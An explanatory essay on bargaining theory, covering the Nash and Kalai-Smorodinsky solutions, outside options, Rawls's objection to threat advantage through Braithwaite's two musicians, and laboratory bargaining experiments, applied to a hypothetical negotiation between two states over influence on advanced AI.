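# Disagreement points and threat points: whether bargaining over AI control rewards raw power

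## How the result of failed talks shapes a bargain

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how people, firms or states divide the benefits of an agreement when several agreements would leave them all better off. The modern theory began when the mathematician John Nash showed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that a few general assumptions pick out a single division. That division depends heavily on what each party would have if the talks failed, so a party with a good alternative to agreement tends to get more. Economists mostly apply the theory to wages and prices, but it also applies to states, including those that might one day negotiate over who controls very capable artificial intelligence.

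The United States and China, the two leading AI states, are already holding talks on AI. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, reported the proposal and added that President Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development because a slowdown would help China catch up. By November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two countries to keep competing while a new dialogue on "superintelligence" covered testing methods and a direct channel for alerts. These talks do not settle who will control the technology. A deal on that would be far more ambitious, similar to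 the one in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, in which the two countries fix their shares of future resources in advance. But Trump's reason for not slowing down already matters for bargaining, because a state that expects to do well without an agreement will want more in return for signing one.

### Two states and one unit of influence

Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating over control of advanced AI, which only A could build alone. For simplicity, suppose also that total influence over the AI is one unit, that the states can divide it however they like, and that each values its share in direct proportion to the share's size. If the talks fail, A builds the AI by itself. The result is worth only 0.6 to A, because a hurried national project brings conflicts and accidents that a joint one would avoid, and 0.1 to B.

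These facts make up a *bargaining problem*: the possible agreements, each party's valuation of them, and what each party gets if there is no agreement. The pair (0.6, 0.1) is the *disagreement point*, and each state's entry in it is its disagreement payoff, or fallback. In their textbook *Bargaining and Markets*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) also require that some agreement leave both parties better off than failure would. That condition holds here because the fallbacks add up to 0.7, so an agreement creates a *surplus* of 0.3, the amount the two states can gain together beyond their fallbacks. A will refuse any share below 0.6 and B any share below 0.1, so any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.9 is possible.

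Nash listed "state trading between two nations" among his examples, but he restricted the 1950 paper to cases in which neither side can affect the other's well-being without its consent. A state that builds advanced AI alone can affect other states without their consent. The example accounts for this by including the harm in B's fallback of 0.1. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations with threats, in which the parties choose the disagreement point themselves by committing in advance to what they will do if talks fail. A disagreement point chosen this way is called a *threat point*.

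Treating a state as a single bargainer with stable preferences is a common but large simplification. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of a race between states to build superintelligence, models states as rational agents that care above all about their own survival. Nash also assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences, which seems implausible for rival AI programmes. Binmore (1991), reviewing Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook, thought the field had made almost no progress on bargaining between parties who lack this knowledge, and called this its big failure. The numbers below are therefore best read as showing the direction and rough size of a fallback's effect on the result.

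### The Nash solution

Nash listed conditions that a settlement between rational parties should meet, then showed that only one rule meets them all. He did not model offers and counter-offers.

The textbook version has four conditions. Efficiency rules out any settlement when another would leave both parties better off. Symmetry requires that two parties in interchangeable positions do equally well. Invariance requires that the settlement stay the same when one party's utilities are re-expressed in different units, because utility, the number that stands for how much a party values an outcome, has no natural zero or scale, much like temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the contested one. It requires that the parties still settle on the same agreement if other agreements they would have passed over become impossible.

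The rule that meets all four is the *Nash solution*. Among the agreements that leave neither party below its fallback, it selects the one that maximises

(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B)

where u_A and u_B are the utilities the parties get from the agreement and d_A and d_B are their disagreement payoffs.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No available agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, and (1, 1) would not have the largest product. So the whole set of agreements fits inside a bigger, symmetric region whose outer edge is the line u_A + u_B = 2. Symmetry and efficiency leave (1, 1) as the only possible answer in that region. Removing the extra agreements gives back the original problem, and since (1, 1) is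 still available, independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps it as the answer.

Symmetry is one of two conditions that matter a good deal for the question of power. It expresses Nash's assumption that the parties have equal bargaining skill. Osborne and Rubinstein conclude that any inequality between the parties must appear in the set of agreements, as the parties value them, or in the disagreement point. A larger army or more data centres therefore affect the bargain only if they change what the parties can agree on or what they would have without agreeing.

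Invariance means that the solution doesn't depend on how one party's satisfaction compares with the other's. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter possessions, and in the solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. These numbers don't show that Bill got the better deal, because the same swap would still be the solution if all of Jack's numbers were doubled. For the same reason, B cannot improve its terms under this rule by showing that it needs influence over AI more than A does.

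In the linear example u_A is simply A's share and u_B is the remainder. Maximising the product gives A a share of

(1 + d_A − d_B) / 2

which for fallbacks of (0.6, 0.1) comes to 0.75. B gets 0.25. Each state receives its fallback plus half the surplus, or 0.15. The formula also shows that A gains exactly as much from lowering B's fallback by some amount as from raising its own by that amount, which gives the stronger party a motive that is not entirely comfortable to contemplate.

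One explanation for why a better fallback helps, even when both sides are equally skilled, dates back to the economist Frederik Zeuthen in 1930 and concerns how much risk of a breakdown each side will accept. Suppose B offers A 0.65 and A holds out for 0.75. A's gain over its fallback is 0.05 under B's offer and 0.15 under its own demand, so A does better by holding out as long as the chance of a breakdown is below two-thirds. B's gain is 0.25 under its own offer and 0.15 under A's demand, so B will accept a risk of at most 40 per cent. Because A will accept more risk, B yields. Osborne and Rubinstein show that an agreement must be the Nash solution if it withstands every challenge of this kind, meaning that whenever one party would run a given risk of breakdown to get something better, the other would run the same risk to keep the agreement.

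Economists sometimes drop the assumption of equal skill and attach an exponent, called a *bargaining weight*, to each party's gain, so that the quantity to maximise becomes (u_A − d_A)^α (u_B − d_B)^β. If A's weight is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, A takes two-thirds of the surplus instead of half, and its share in the linear example rises from 0.75 to 0.8. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the weights to represent a person's confidence in competing moral theories. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, derive them from patience. When two parties trade offers and both prefer to agree sooner, a party that discounts the future half as fast as its rival gets two-thirds of what they are dividing. A state that leads in AI today but expects to lose its lead would presumably be the impatient one, so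 its weight could be low even while its fallback was still high.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Osborne and Rubinstein call independence of irrelevant alternatives problematic. If negotiators reach a compromise by making concessions from their opening demands, agreements they don't choose can still affect the result.

Suppose that in the linear example both fallbacks are zero, so the states split influence evenly, and that B then loses the ability to use more than half a unit. The Nash solution does not change, because the even split is still available. Yet B has lost all of its best outcomes and A has lost none, so one might well expect A's bargaining position to be stronger. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) makes the general complaint that the condition requires the same choice even when a smaller set of agreements has greatly altered the balance of bargaining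 power.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with a condition called monotonicity. Suppose the set of possible agreements grows so that A's best possible outcome is unchanged, but B can now get at least as much as before at every level of utility A might demand. Monotonicity requires that B not end up worse off. The Nash solution can violate this condition, even though it sounds hard to object to. Suppose each party gets 0 if talks fail and 1 from its favourite outcome, and the parties can agree on a compromise worth 0.75 to each or on a lottery between that compromise and either party's favourite outcome. The Nash solution is the compromise. Now expand the options to include any lottery between an outcome worth 0 to A and 1 to B and an outcome worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B. B can now get more than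 before at every positive level of utility for A, but the Nash solution moves to the second of these outcomes, and B's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is the efficient agreement that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. That gain is what the party would receive, above its fallback, if the other party got only its own fallback. In the variant where B cannot use more than half a unit, the largest possible gain is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so A gets 0.667 and B gets 0.333.

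The change of rule makes no difference in the original linear example. With fallbacks of (0.6, 0.1), A can get at most 0.9 and B at most 0.4. Each state's largest possible gain is therefore 0.3, and each gets half of it, which again gives A 0.75. Housman (2025), in *The Bargaining Problem*, a lecture on Nash's work, points out that efficiency, symmetry and invariance are enough to settle any problem in which the agreements that beat the fallbacks form a right-angled triangle. The answer is the midpoint of the long side. Both rules satisfy those three conditions, so the disputed fourth condition doesn't affect the result. Housman had students try something close to this, giving pairs four minutes to split $10 and a bag of chocolate, with $4 for one of them and nothing for the other if they failed. If the chocolate is left out and money is counted as utility, both rules give $7 and $3.

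Switching rules will therefore not help someone who dislikes the influence of fallbacks. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* derives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule partly from the requirement that a party do better when its fallback improves, unless both parties can get their best possible outcomes at once. The paper classes this as a fairness requirement.

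### When one side is more afraid of a breakdown

The two rules give different results when the parties differ in their attitude to risk. Suppose A still values its share in proportion to its size, but B values its share by the square root of its size. A quarter of the influence is then worth half as much to B as all of it, which makes B so averse to risk that it would be indifferent between a guaranteed quarter and a coin toss for everything or nothing.

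When the fallbacks are (0, 0) and A's share is x, the Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x), which gives x = 0.667. Each party's highest possible utility is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives them equal utilities. Then x = √(1 − x), so x = 0.618. Two states with the same attitude to risk would have split evenly under either rule, so B's caution reduces its share under both, and by more under Nash's.

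If A's fallback rises to 0.5 and B's stays at zero, maximising (x − 0.5)√(1 − x) gives A 0.833. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, each side gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which is 0.5 for A and √0.5 for B, so A gets 0.809. B's share halves in both cases.

| How B values its share | Fallbacks (A, B) | A's share, Nash | A's share, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
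| In proportion | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| By its square root | (0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| By its square root | (0.5, 0) | 0.833 | 0.809 |

In the curved example, the choice of rule changes A's share by at most 0.05. The better fallback changes it by 0.17 under Nash's rule and 0.19 under the other rule. At least on these numbers, the choice of disagreement point matters much more than the choice of rule.

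Osborne and Rubinstein prove that when two parties divide a sum of money under the Nash solution, if one becomes more risk-averse, the other's share never falls and generally rises. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises both its share and the chance that the talks collapse. In this model, evenly matched parties split equally, because whoever had the larger share would have more to lose from a collapse and would become less tough, but if one party is more risk-averse, it gets less. If that carries over to states, a government that takes the dangers of an AI race more seriously than its rival does may get worse terms as a result.

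### Walking out, and being stuck

So far A's 0.6 has been what A gets if the talks fail, but talks can fail in more than one way. Binmore and colleagues' 1989 survey distinguishes three: a party leaves to take something better elsewhere, an outside event cuts the negotiations short, or the parties stay deadlocked forever. An *outside option* is what a party can get by leaving the talks, as distinct from what it receives while they are deadlocked.

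Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied parties who take turns making offers and want to settle either because delay makes a deal worth less to them or because the talks might break down. As those pressures become very small, the result approaches the Nash solution, provided the modeller chooses the right disagreement point. That point is what the parties get in deadlock if delay is the main pressure, and what they would get after a breakdown if the main pressure is the risk of an outside event ending the talks. Neither point includes a party's outside option, which is what it could get by walking out. The outside option acts only as a floor, so it changes nothing unless it is worth more than the party would get by staying. In that case, the party gets exactly the value of the option and the other side keeps the rest.

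In the linear example, suppose neither state gets anything while the talks are deadlocked, and A can leave at any time to build AI alone, for 0.6. Without that possibility, the two would split evenly. Since 0.6 is better than 0.5, B has to match it. But B has no reason to offer more, because if A demanded 0.75 and B refused, A could do no better than leave and take 0.6. So A gets 0.6, compared with 0.75 when the same number was treated as its fallback. B's outside option of 0.1 has no effect. An outside option worth only 0.4 to A would have no effect either, because A would get less by leaving than the 0.5 it would get from an even split.

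*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compared this prediction with the older practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs, and reported that the floor principle did well by comparison. The principle depends on the bargaining procedure, however. Osborne and Rubinstein analyze a version where the party with the option can leave only after the other side rejects its offer. That party can then effectively make a final offer, and if both sides are patient, an option worth 0.6 can lead to agreements that give its owner anywhere from about 0.6 to nearly the whole unit.

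I think that, in these models, which description fits a state that could build advanced AI alone depends on what the state does during the talks.

If A must leave the talks before it can start building, perhaps because both states have frozen development while they negotiate, the solo project is an outside option and A gets 0.6. If A keeps building throughout the talks, it gets close to 0.6 even during a deadlock, and can claim the full 0.75 in a bargain. Binmore and colleagues treat strikes in the same way, using what the firm and the workers receive during the strike as the fallbacks in a wage negotiation. A can also claim 0.75 if it has stopped building but a crisis might end the talks and free it to resume, provided that fear of such a crisis is the main pressure to settle. On these numbers, a freeze that lasts as long as the talks is worth 0.15 of the total influence to B, which gives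 B good reason to ask for one before bargaining starts and A good reason to refuse.

### What parties will agree and what they ought to agree

Nash described his solution as a "fair bargain", but Binmore insists in his review that Nash was studying how rational agents bargain and never meant to design a fair scheme of arbitration. Osborne and Rubinstein likewise leave the question of what agreement would be just outside the scope of their book. On this reading, 0.75 for A is a forecast, not evidence that A deserves three-quarters of the influence over advanced AI.

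Symmetry guarantees equal treatment only to parties whose positions are already equal. It can still look like a moral principle, which may be partly why people treat the two questions as one. With equal fallbacks, A would have received 0.5. The additional 0.25 is its *threat advantage*, the better terms a party gets because a breakdown would hurt it less than it would hurt the other. The philosopher John Rawls objected that dividing according to threat advantage is not justice. Others have replied by keeping the formula but using a *normative disagreement point*, one chosen because it is fair, whether or not it is what would happen if talks failed.

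A normative disagreement point changes the formula's result without changing what A can do if it refuses. Suppose an arbitrator decides that neither state has any prior claim and sets the point at (0, 0). The linear formula then gives each state 0.5. A can get 0.6 alone, so it has no self-interested reason to sign. To give A at least 0.6 under the formula, the arbitrator would have to choose a point that places A at least 0.2 ahead of B.

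## Two musicians and Rawls's objection to threat advantage

The philosophical argument over threat advantage goes back to an invented example in Braithwaite (1955), *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in adjoining flats, and each can hear the other play. Richard Braithwaite, a philosopher at Cambridge, asked how the two should share out their evenings, rather than trying to predict what they would do. He thought game theory might transform moral philosophy as statistics had transformed the social sciences. According to Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite wanted to give an exact meaning to "fair play" between two people whose interests partly conflict.

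On any evening, one of four things can happen. Braithwaite gave each man's preferences among them as ratios, and the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa later turned the ratios into numbers that run from 0 for a man's worst outcome to 1 for his best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) uses these numbers:

| What happens | Value to Luke | Value to Matthew |
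|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Each man would most like to play alone, and his second choice is to listen to the other. They differ only in how they rank the two remaining outcomes. Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, and Matthew prefers the reverse.

### How Braithwaite divided the evenings

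Luke's numbers and Matthew's are on separate scales, so Braithwaite needed a common unit to compare them. Each man has a prudential strategy, which guarantees him as much as possible whatever the other does. Luke's is to play on a quarter of evenings, chosen at random, and Matthew's is to play on a fifth. Each also has a counter-prudential strategy, which keeps the other's best possible result as low as it can be. Luke's is to play on nine evenings in ten, and Matthew's is to play on five in eight. As Suppes explains, Braithwaite assumed that each man would benefit equally if he switched from his prudential to his counter-prudential strategy while the other stayed prudential. Luke would gain 0.368 on his own scale and Matthew 0.307 on his, so multiplying Luke's numbers by 5 and Matthew's by 6 puts them on the same scale.

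Suppose next that each man cares only about how far ahead of the other he is. Both will then play every evening, because playing improves a man's relative position whatever his neighbour does. Their threat point is therefore the outcome in which both play, which leaves Matthew ahead by 2/3 on the common scale.

Finally, Braithwaite kept Matthew's lead at 2/3 and looked for the arrangement that was best for both men. They should take turns, so that exactly one of them plays each evening. If Luke plays on a fraction p of the evenings, his value is (1 + p)/2 and Matthew's is 1 − 7p/9, and the lead stays the same when

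5(1 + p)/2 − 6(1 − 7p/9) = −2/3

which gives p = 17/43. Luke plays on 17 evenings out of every 43 and Matthew on 26. These are also the figures that Rawls reported when he attacked the solution. In common units, both men gain the same amount compared with the din.

The weakest step in Braithwaite's argument is the common unit. He defended it with the geometry of a parabola, and Suppes, who admired the lecture, doubted that two quarrelling bachelors would accept an arbitrator's advice on that basis. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also favour Matthew, but they divide the evenings differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* put Luke's share under the Nash solution at 1/14, or about 3 evenings in 43. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives him 4/11, which rounds to 16 evenings, with 27 for Matthew. (The notes print this share as 4/14, apparently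 by mistake.)

### What Matthew gains by tolerating noise

Rawls thought that Matthew's threat advantage came purely from the two men's different feelings about noise and silence. One way to test this is to change only those feelings and repeat Braithwaite's steps. If Matthew also prefers silence to both men playing, with silence worth 1/9 to him and both playing worth 0, his lead over Luke almost disappears. If Luke's two lowest values are also swapped, so that only he prefers noise to silence, the original result is exactly reversed.

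| Who prefers silence to both playing | Luke's evenings | Matthew's evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Luke only (Braithwaite's case) | 17 | 26 |
| Both men | 21 | 22 |
| Matthew only | 26 | 17 |

Eight of Matthew's nine extra evenings come from his minding the noise less than Luke does, and the ninth comes from other differences in their tastes. Matthew gets more evenings because a breakdown would be Luke's worst outcome but only Matthew's second worst, not because he plays better, needs the practice more or has an older claim to the building.

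The Nash solution is much worse for Luke, but mostly for a reason other than threat advantage. Even if both men hated the din, it would give him only about 6 evenings in 43. Luke gets half of his highest possible value from hearing Matthew play alone, and the rule counts this as part of his gain from the agreement. Removing threat advantage would therefore not be enough to make this division look fair.

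### Rawls's footnote

Rawls (1958) replied in a long footnote in *Justice as Fairness* by changing the instruments. Suppose Matthew plays the drums, Luke plays violin sonatas, and Matthew does not care whether Luke is playing. On Braithwaite's analysis, Rawls wrote, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever and as often as he liked. This is because, if talks fail, Matthew plays every evening and has everything he wants, so he would lose by giving up even one. Luke can improve his own evening only by putting the violin away. Rawls concluded that "to each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness."

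Braithwaite takes as given that, when the calculation begins, each man knows who he is, what he plays and how much noise he can stand. Rawls thought that no analysis of fairness could start there, because nothing in the set-up made either man consider a principle that he would also have to live under if he were in the other's place.

Rawls's own procedure made people do that. The members of a society first agree on the principles by which they will judge complaints about their institutions, and those principles then bind them in cases they cannot foresee. Someone who might later be the violinist has a reason not to propose a rule that favours drummers. Rawls compared this caution to that of a person designing an institution in which an enemy would assign him his place.

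In Rawls's 1958 account, the parties knew their present circumstances but not their future. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), they no longer know their present circumstances either. They choose principles from what Rawls called the original position, behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their own characteristics or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, their own ideas about what makes a life good. Behind the veil, Luke and Matthew could not argue from their tolerance for noise because neither would know how much he had. The book also contains the best-known version of the objection: "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice."

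Rawls repeated the objection thirty years later in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*. In the passage, which Otsuka (2025) reproduces in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls treats political power, wealth and inborn talent the same way as threat advantage. He holds that fair conditions for an agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. In *Political Liberalism*, he also argued that gains should be measured against an equal division, and that an agreement could benefit everyone compared with an unjust present without being fair.

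### The objection applied to a state

The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. A division is fair only if it follows from principles that each party could accept without knowing which position it would occupy.
2. A bargaining solution takes the parties' actual positions as given, and gives more to the party that would lose less from a breakdown.
3. A party may lose less from a breakdown because of something that gives it no claim to a larger share.
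4. Parties who did not know their positions would not accept a principle that rewarded such things.
5. So the fact that a division is the solution to a bargaining problem does not make it fair, and any share that comes from threat advantage needs some other justification.

Step 2 clearly applies to states A and B, where A's better fallback raises its share of influence over advanced AI from 0.5 to 0.75. Rawls also meant his principles to cover more than individuals. He allowed "person" to mean a nation, and in *A Theory of Justice* he imagined representatives of nations who do not know how strong their own countries are.

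Step 3 is more open to dispute than it was for the musicians. Tolerating a trumpet doesn't entitle anyone to anything, but A may have spent decades training engineers and building chip factories, and could say that its lead is an achievement. Rawls would presumably answer that a fair agreement has to set aside accumulated advantages such as a large economy and a fortunate history. That answer is weaker between states than within one, because his later passage concerns principles for a single society. Part of A's advantage also comes from the harm its solo project would cause B, rather than from what A can make, much as Luke's worst evening is one on which Matthew plays over him. David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from bargaining, would remove that kind of harm from the starting point and keep the rest of A's advantage.

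A may not agree to step 1. Rawls's 1958 procedure works on self-interested parties because they are uncertain about the future, and because he assumed they were equal enough in power that none could normally dominate the others. A state that expects a lasting lead in AI has no such uncertainty and may soon be able to dominate, so it has little reason to fear a rule that favours the strong. The veil of ignorance solves this in theory by removing A's knowledge of its own position, which is impossible with a real government.

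### Prediction and justification

In the footnote, Rawls did not object to game theory as mathematics, or as an account of how rational and amoral egoists would behave, which he thought was sometimes how people do behave. The encyclopedia's 2021 entry similarly distinguishes using game theory to explain moral practices from using it to justify them. Nash's theory can be defended on these grounds, at least as Binmore reads it, but Braithwaite's cannot, because he was offering advice on what would be fair.

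People can easily slide from one use to the other because they often count a negotiation as a success if it ends in a deal. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, found social scientists doing this and gave an example of what goes wrong. Rich and Poor can share $1,000 if they agree on how to divide it. Rich offers $100 and threatens to walk out, and Poor, who needs the money, accepts. Both are better off, and they may even be equally satisfied if $100 means as much to Poor as $900 does to Rich. Luban still expected most people to find the result outrageous.

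### What the strong need in order to sign

A more serious defence comes from philosophers in a tradition that runs from Thomas Hobbes to Gauthier, who see moral rules as terms of cooperation that leave everyone better off. If that is right, the rules must benefit the strong too, and so must take some account of what the strong could get without them. The political philosopher Brian Barry called this view justice as mutual advantage, and contrasted it with justice as impartiality. On the mutual advantage view, an even split is a poor candidate for a just agreement on AI, since A would do better by refusing.

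This defence justifies only part of what A gains from its threat advantage. Mutual advantage requires just that each party do better than its fallback, and in the AI example any share for A between 0.6 and 0.9 does that. A gains 0.25 from its threat advantage under the Nash solution. The first 0.1 is needed to bring A up to its fallback of 0.6. The other 0.15 is A's half of the surplus, and A would do no worse by signing even if B kept the whole surplus. Giving A half needs a further argument, perhaps that the two should gain equally from cooperating.

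The defence does not support any particular division of evenings between Braithwaite's musicians. Matthew gets 1/9 when both play at once and 2/9 from listening to Luke, so he would gain even from an agreement that never let him play. The same is true of Luke. Every way of taking turns is mutually advantageous, so mutual advantage cannot be a reason for choosing 26 evenings over 22. The drummer, by contrast, will not give up a single evening, because his fallback is already his best outcome. The better a party's fallback, the more of its advantage the defence can justify, up to all of it for a party that needs nothing from the others.

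That also makes the view hard to accept. Rawls traced it to the Greek Sophists, who regarded justice as a truce between people of roughly equal strength who would dominate each other if they could. On this view, the reason for the truce disappears once one side becomes much stronger, so a state that no longer needed anything from its rivals would owe them nothing.

Rawls's parties are also self-interested, and he says that each will insist on some advantage to himself. He can promise everyone an advantage and still ignore bargaining power only because he measures the advantage from an equal division. A strong party that has never been in a position of equality can ask why it should accept that benchmark. Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, try to show that rational bargainers could reach Rawls's conclusion without using threat advantage. Their parties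 start from equality and move to the most equal arrangement in which no one can gain without someone else losing. The bargaining is cooperative throughout, but the starting point rests on the moral premise that differences in talent and endowment are arbitrary and should not affect the initial shares.

Fisher and McClennen also defend the argument against the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought it inconsistent to start from equality for that reason and then accept inequality. They answer that it would be irrational to keep equal shares when everyone could have more. Their answer is good when the larger shares depend on unavoidable incentives. It is less convincing when the stronger party creates the need for the incentive by refusing to cooperate for less, as A does when it turns down 0.5. Rawls called such inequalities concessions to human nature, and a concession to a state's unwillingness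 to sign looks rather similar.

### Wages, lawsuits and the limits of the Nash solution

People who reject threat advantage in principle seem to accept it in practice. A firm that can outlast a strike pays lower wages than one that cannot. Luban notes that the great majority of lawsuits end in settlements that the lawyers negotiate, and a plaintiff who cannot afford to wait for a trial will usually take less. If these outcomes are tolerable, it may seem odd to hold a treaty on AI to a stricter standard.

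But most of these bargains take place inside institutions that affect the fallbacks. A worker's fallback depends on unemployment benefits and the right to strike, and a plaintiff's on what a court would award. Luban argues that a legal settlement is successful only if it provides what a trial would, namely a fair procedure, a neutral outcome and a chance for each side to put its case. A strong legal position is also a kind of threat advantage, but one that a reasonably fair court has helped to create. A and B have no such court over them. Luban says that negotiation is the only possible alternative to violence between states, which is a strong reason to bargain but does not guarantee a fair result.

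Even within a legal system, the Nash solution can make a desperate bargain look balanced. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the example of workers in a labour market with high unemployment, who accept terrible wages because they may starve without a job. Suppose a worker and a firm can produce one unit together, and that failing to agree is worth nothing to the firm and −0.6 to the worker because of hunger. The linear formula gives the worker 0.2 and the firm 0.8. Each gains 0.8, so the rule treats them symmetrically, but the worker is still badly paid. Sen argued that a solution can divide the gains evenly and leave exploitation untouched, because the exploitation was already in the fallbacks. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, later examined bargaining within households, where perceptions also matter, including those of how much each person contributes.

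Barry returned to the musicians and objected that Braithwaite's solution and its rivals all divide utility. He thought they should divide opportunity instead. In the simplest version, the two men would have equal chances to play, however much either enjoyed or hated the other's music. Luke would no longer lose evenings because he liked listening to the trumpet, and Matthew would no longer gain any by being hard to disturb.

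For the two states, Barry's change would remove the inequality that comes from B's caution, but not the inequality that comes from A's ability to build the AI alone. When both fallbacks were zero and B was the more cautious state, the Nash solution gave A two-thirds of the influence. Dividing influence equally, instead of the satisfaction each state gets from it, would give B half. But the musicians' bargaining power came from their tastes, while A's comes from an opportunity that B does not have, and someone would still have to decide whether A may use that opportunity as a bargaining advantage.

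## Laboratory bargains with unequal fallbacks

In bargaining experiments, the stronger party usually gets less than the theory predicts, even though nobody stops it from using its advantage. Economists typically give two people a sum of money to divide, tell them what each will get if they fail to agree, and compare the deals with the theory's predictions. If each person's utility equals the money she receives, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both imply that a person should gain £1 when her own fallback rises by £1 and the other person's falls by £1. Her actual gain in pounds, or response, measures how much fallbacks matter. A response of 1 matches the theory, and a response of 0 means that fallbacks make no difference.

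### How much a better fallback is worth

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, estimated this response for 176 people, mostly students, at the University of Aberdeen. Before bargaining over £10, each person spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers and earned a fallback of 15p per string. The experimenters gave one member of each pair shorter strings without telling the participants, so fallbacks were usually unequal but seemed to reflect effort. Half of the participants then made one simultaneous demand each and got only their fallbacks if the pair's demands totalled more than £10. The other half had two minutes to exchange offers.

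| How the pair bargained | Larger fallback | Response (theory: 1) | Even splits, as a share of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demand each | Below £5 | 0.25 | 54% |
| One demand each | Above £5 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Exchange of offers | Below £5 | 0.68 | 42% |
| Exchange of offers | Above £5 | 0.87 | 8% |

Only the last response is statistically indistinguishable from 1. In an earlier experiment by the same two economists, a random draw set the fallbacks, which never exceeded 45 per cent of the money. The response was about 0.4 when bargainers made single demands and 0.6 when they exchanged offers. Earning a fallback therefore seems to matter less than whether it exceeds half the total. When it does, its owner would lose money by splitting evenly, and even splits almost disappear.

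Risk aversion can't explain the weak response. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that the Nash solution still predicts a response of at least 1 under two standard models of risk aversion.

### A floor or a starting point

When one party has a strong fallback, a response close to 1 is not enough to confirm the Nash solution, because the rule economists call "deal-me-out" would produce it too. Under that rule, the parties split the money evenly unless one has a fallback worth more than half, in which case that party receives the value of its fallback. Theory treats outside options the same way. Suppose the parties are dividing £10 and their fallbacks are £6 and £1. The Nash solution gives the stronger party £7.50, and deal-me-out gives it £6. If the fallbacks change to £7 and nothing, the two figures rise to £8.50 and £7. The response is 1 under both rules, although the stronger party gets £1.50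 more under Nash's.

We can tell the rules apart only by looking at the shares. Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, ran an online experiment in which 742 people in the United States bargained over 100 tokens. Each pair had a minute to exchange offers, and the experimenters ruled out an exact 50–50 split so that people would have to bargain. In the version without any threat, when the fallbacks were 60 and 30, the Nash solution would have given 65 tokens to the stronger party and 35 to the weaker. The average agreement was 60.2 to 39.8, which gave the weaker party nearly all of the 10-token surplus.

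This is the floor that *An Outside Option Experiment* supported for outside options, but these 60 tokens were an ordinary disagreement payoff. In theory, their owner should have received half of the surplus as well. A freeze on development during the talks is, in theory, worth 0.15 to state B. But if governments also treated every strong fallback as a floor, state A would get about 0.6 with or without a freeze, and B would gain little from one.

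Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, also found more support for deal-me-out than for Nash. Their 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo played the owners of imaginary chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens and could send messages as well as offers. Every egg earned its owner one euro cent or one yen. Across twelve situations with different fallbacks, taxes and numbers of eggs per hen, equal earnings were the most common agreement. Deal-me-out came closest to the agreements on average, while the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions did poorly.

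Some people even accepted less than their fallback. In one situation, one farmer's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, and without a deal the first farmer would have had 180 eggs and the second 30. Equal earnings meant 100 eggs each, 80 fewer than the first farmer would have had by refusing. Yet more than half of the agreements in this situation left someone with less than their fallback. In another situation, the hens were equally productive and the fallbacks were 90 and 30 hens, or 0.6 and 0.2 of the total, close to the position of the two states. About a fifth of those agreements gave one side less than its fallback.

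Deal-me-out is not quite right either. It predicts that a fallback worth less than half of the total has no effect. But in Aberdeen, when people could exchange offers, such fallbacks had about two-thirds of the effect that the Nash solution implies. The results are more consistent on the direction of the error than on its size. A strong party gets more than a weak one, but often not much more than its fallback.

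### How often talks failed

Every pair in Aberdeen could have gained from a deal, but 38 per cent of the pairs making single demands and 20 per cent of those exchanging offers failed to reach one. The failure rate in Paris and Tokyo was 14 per cent.

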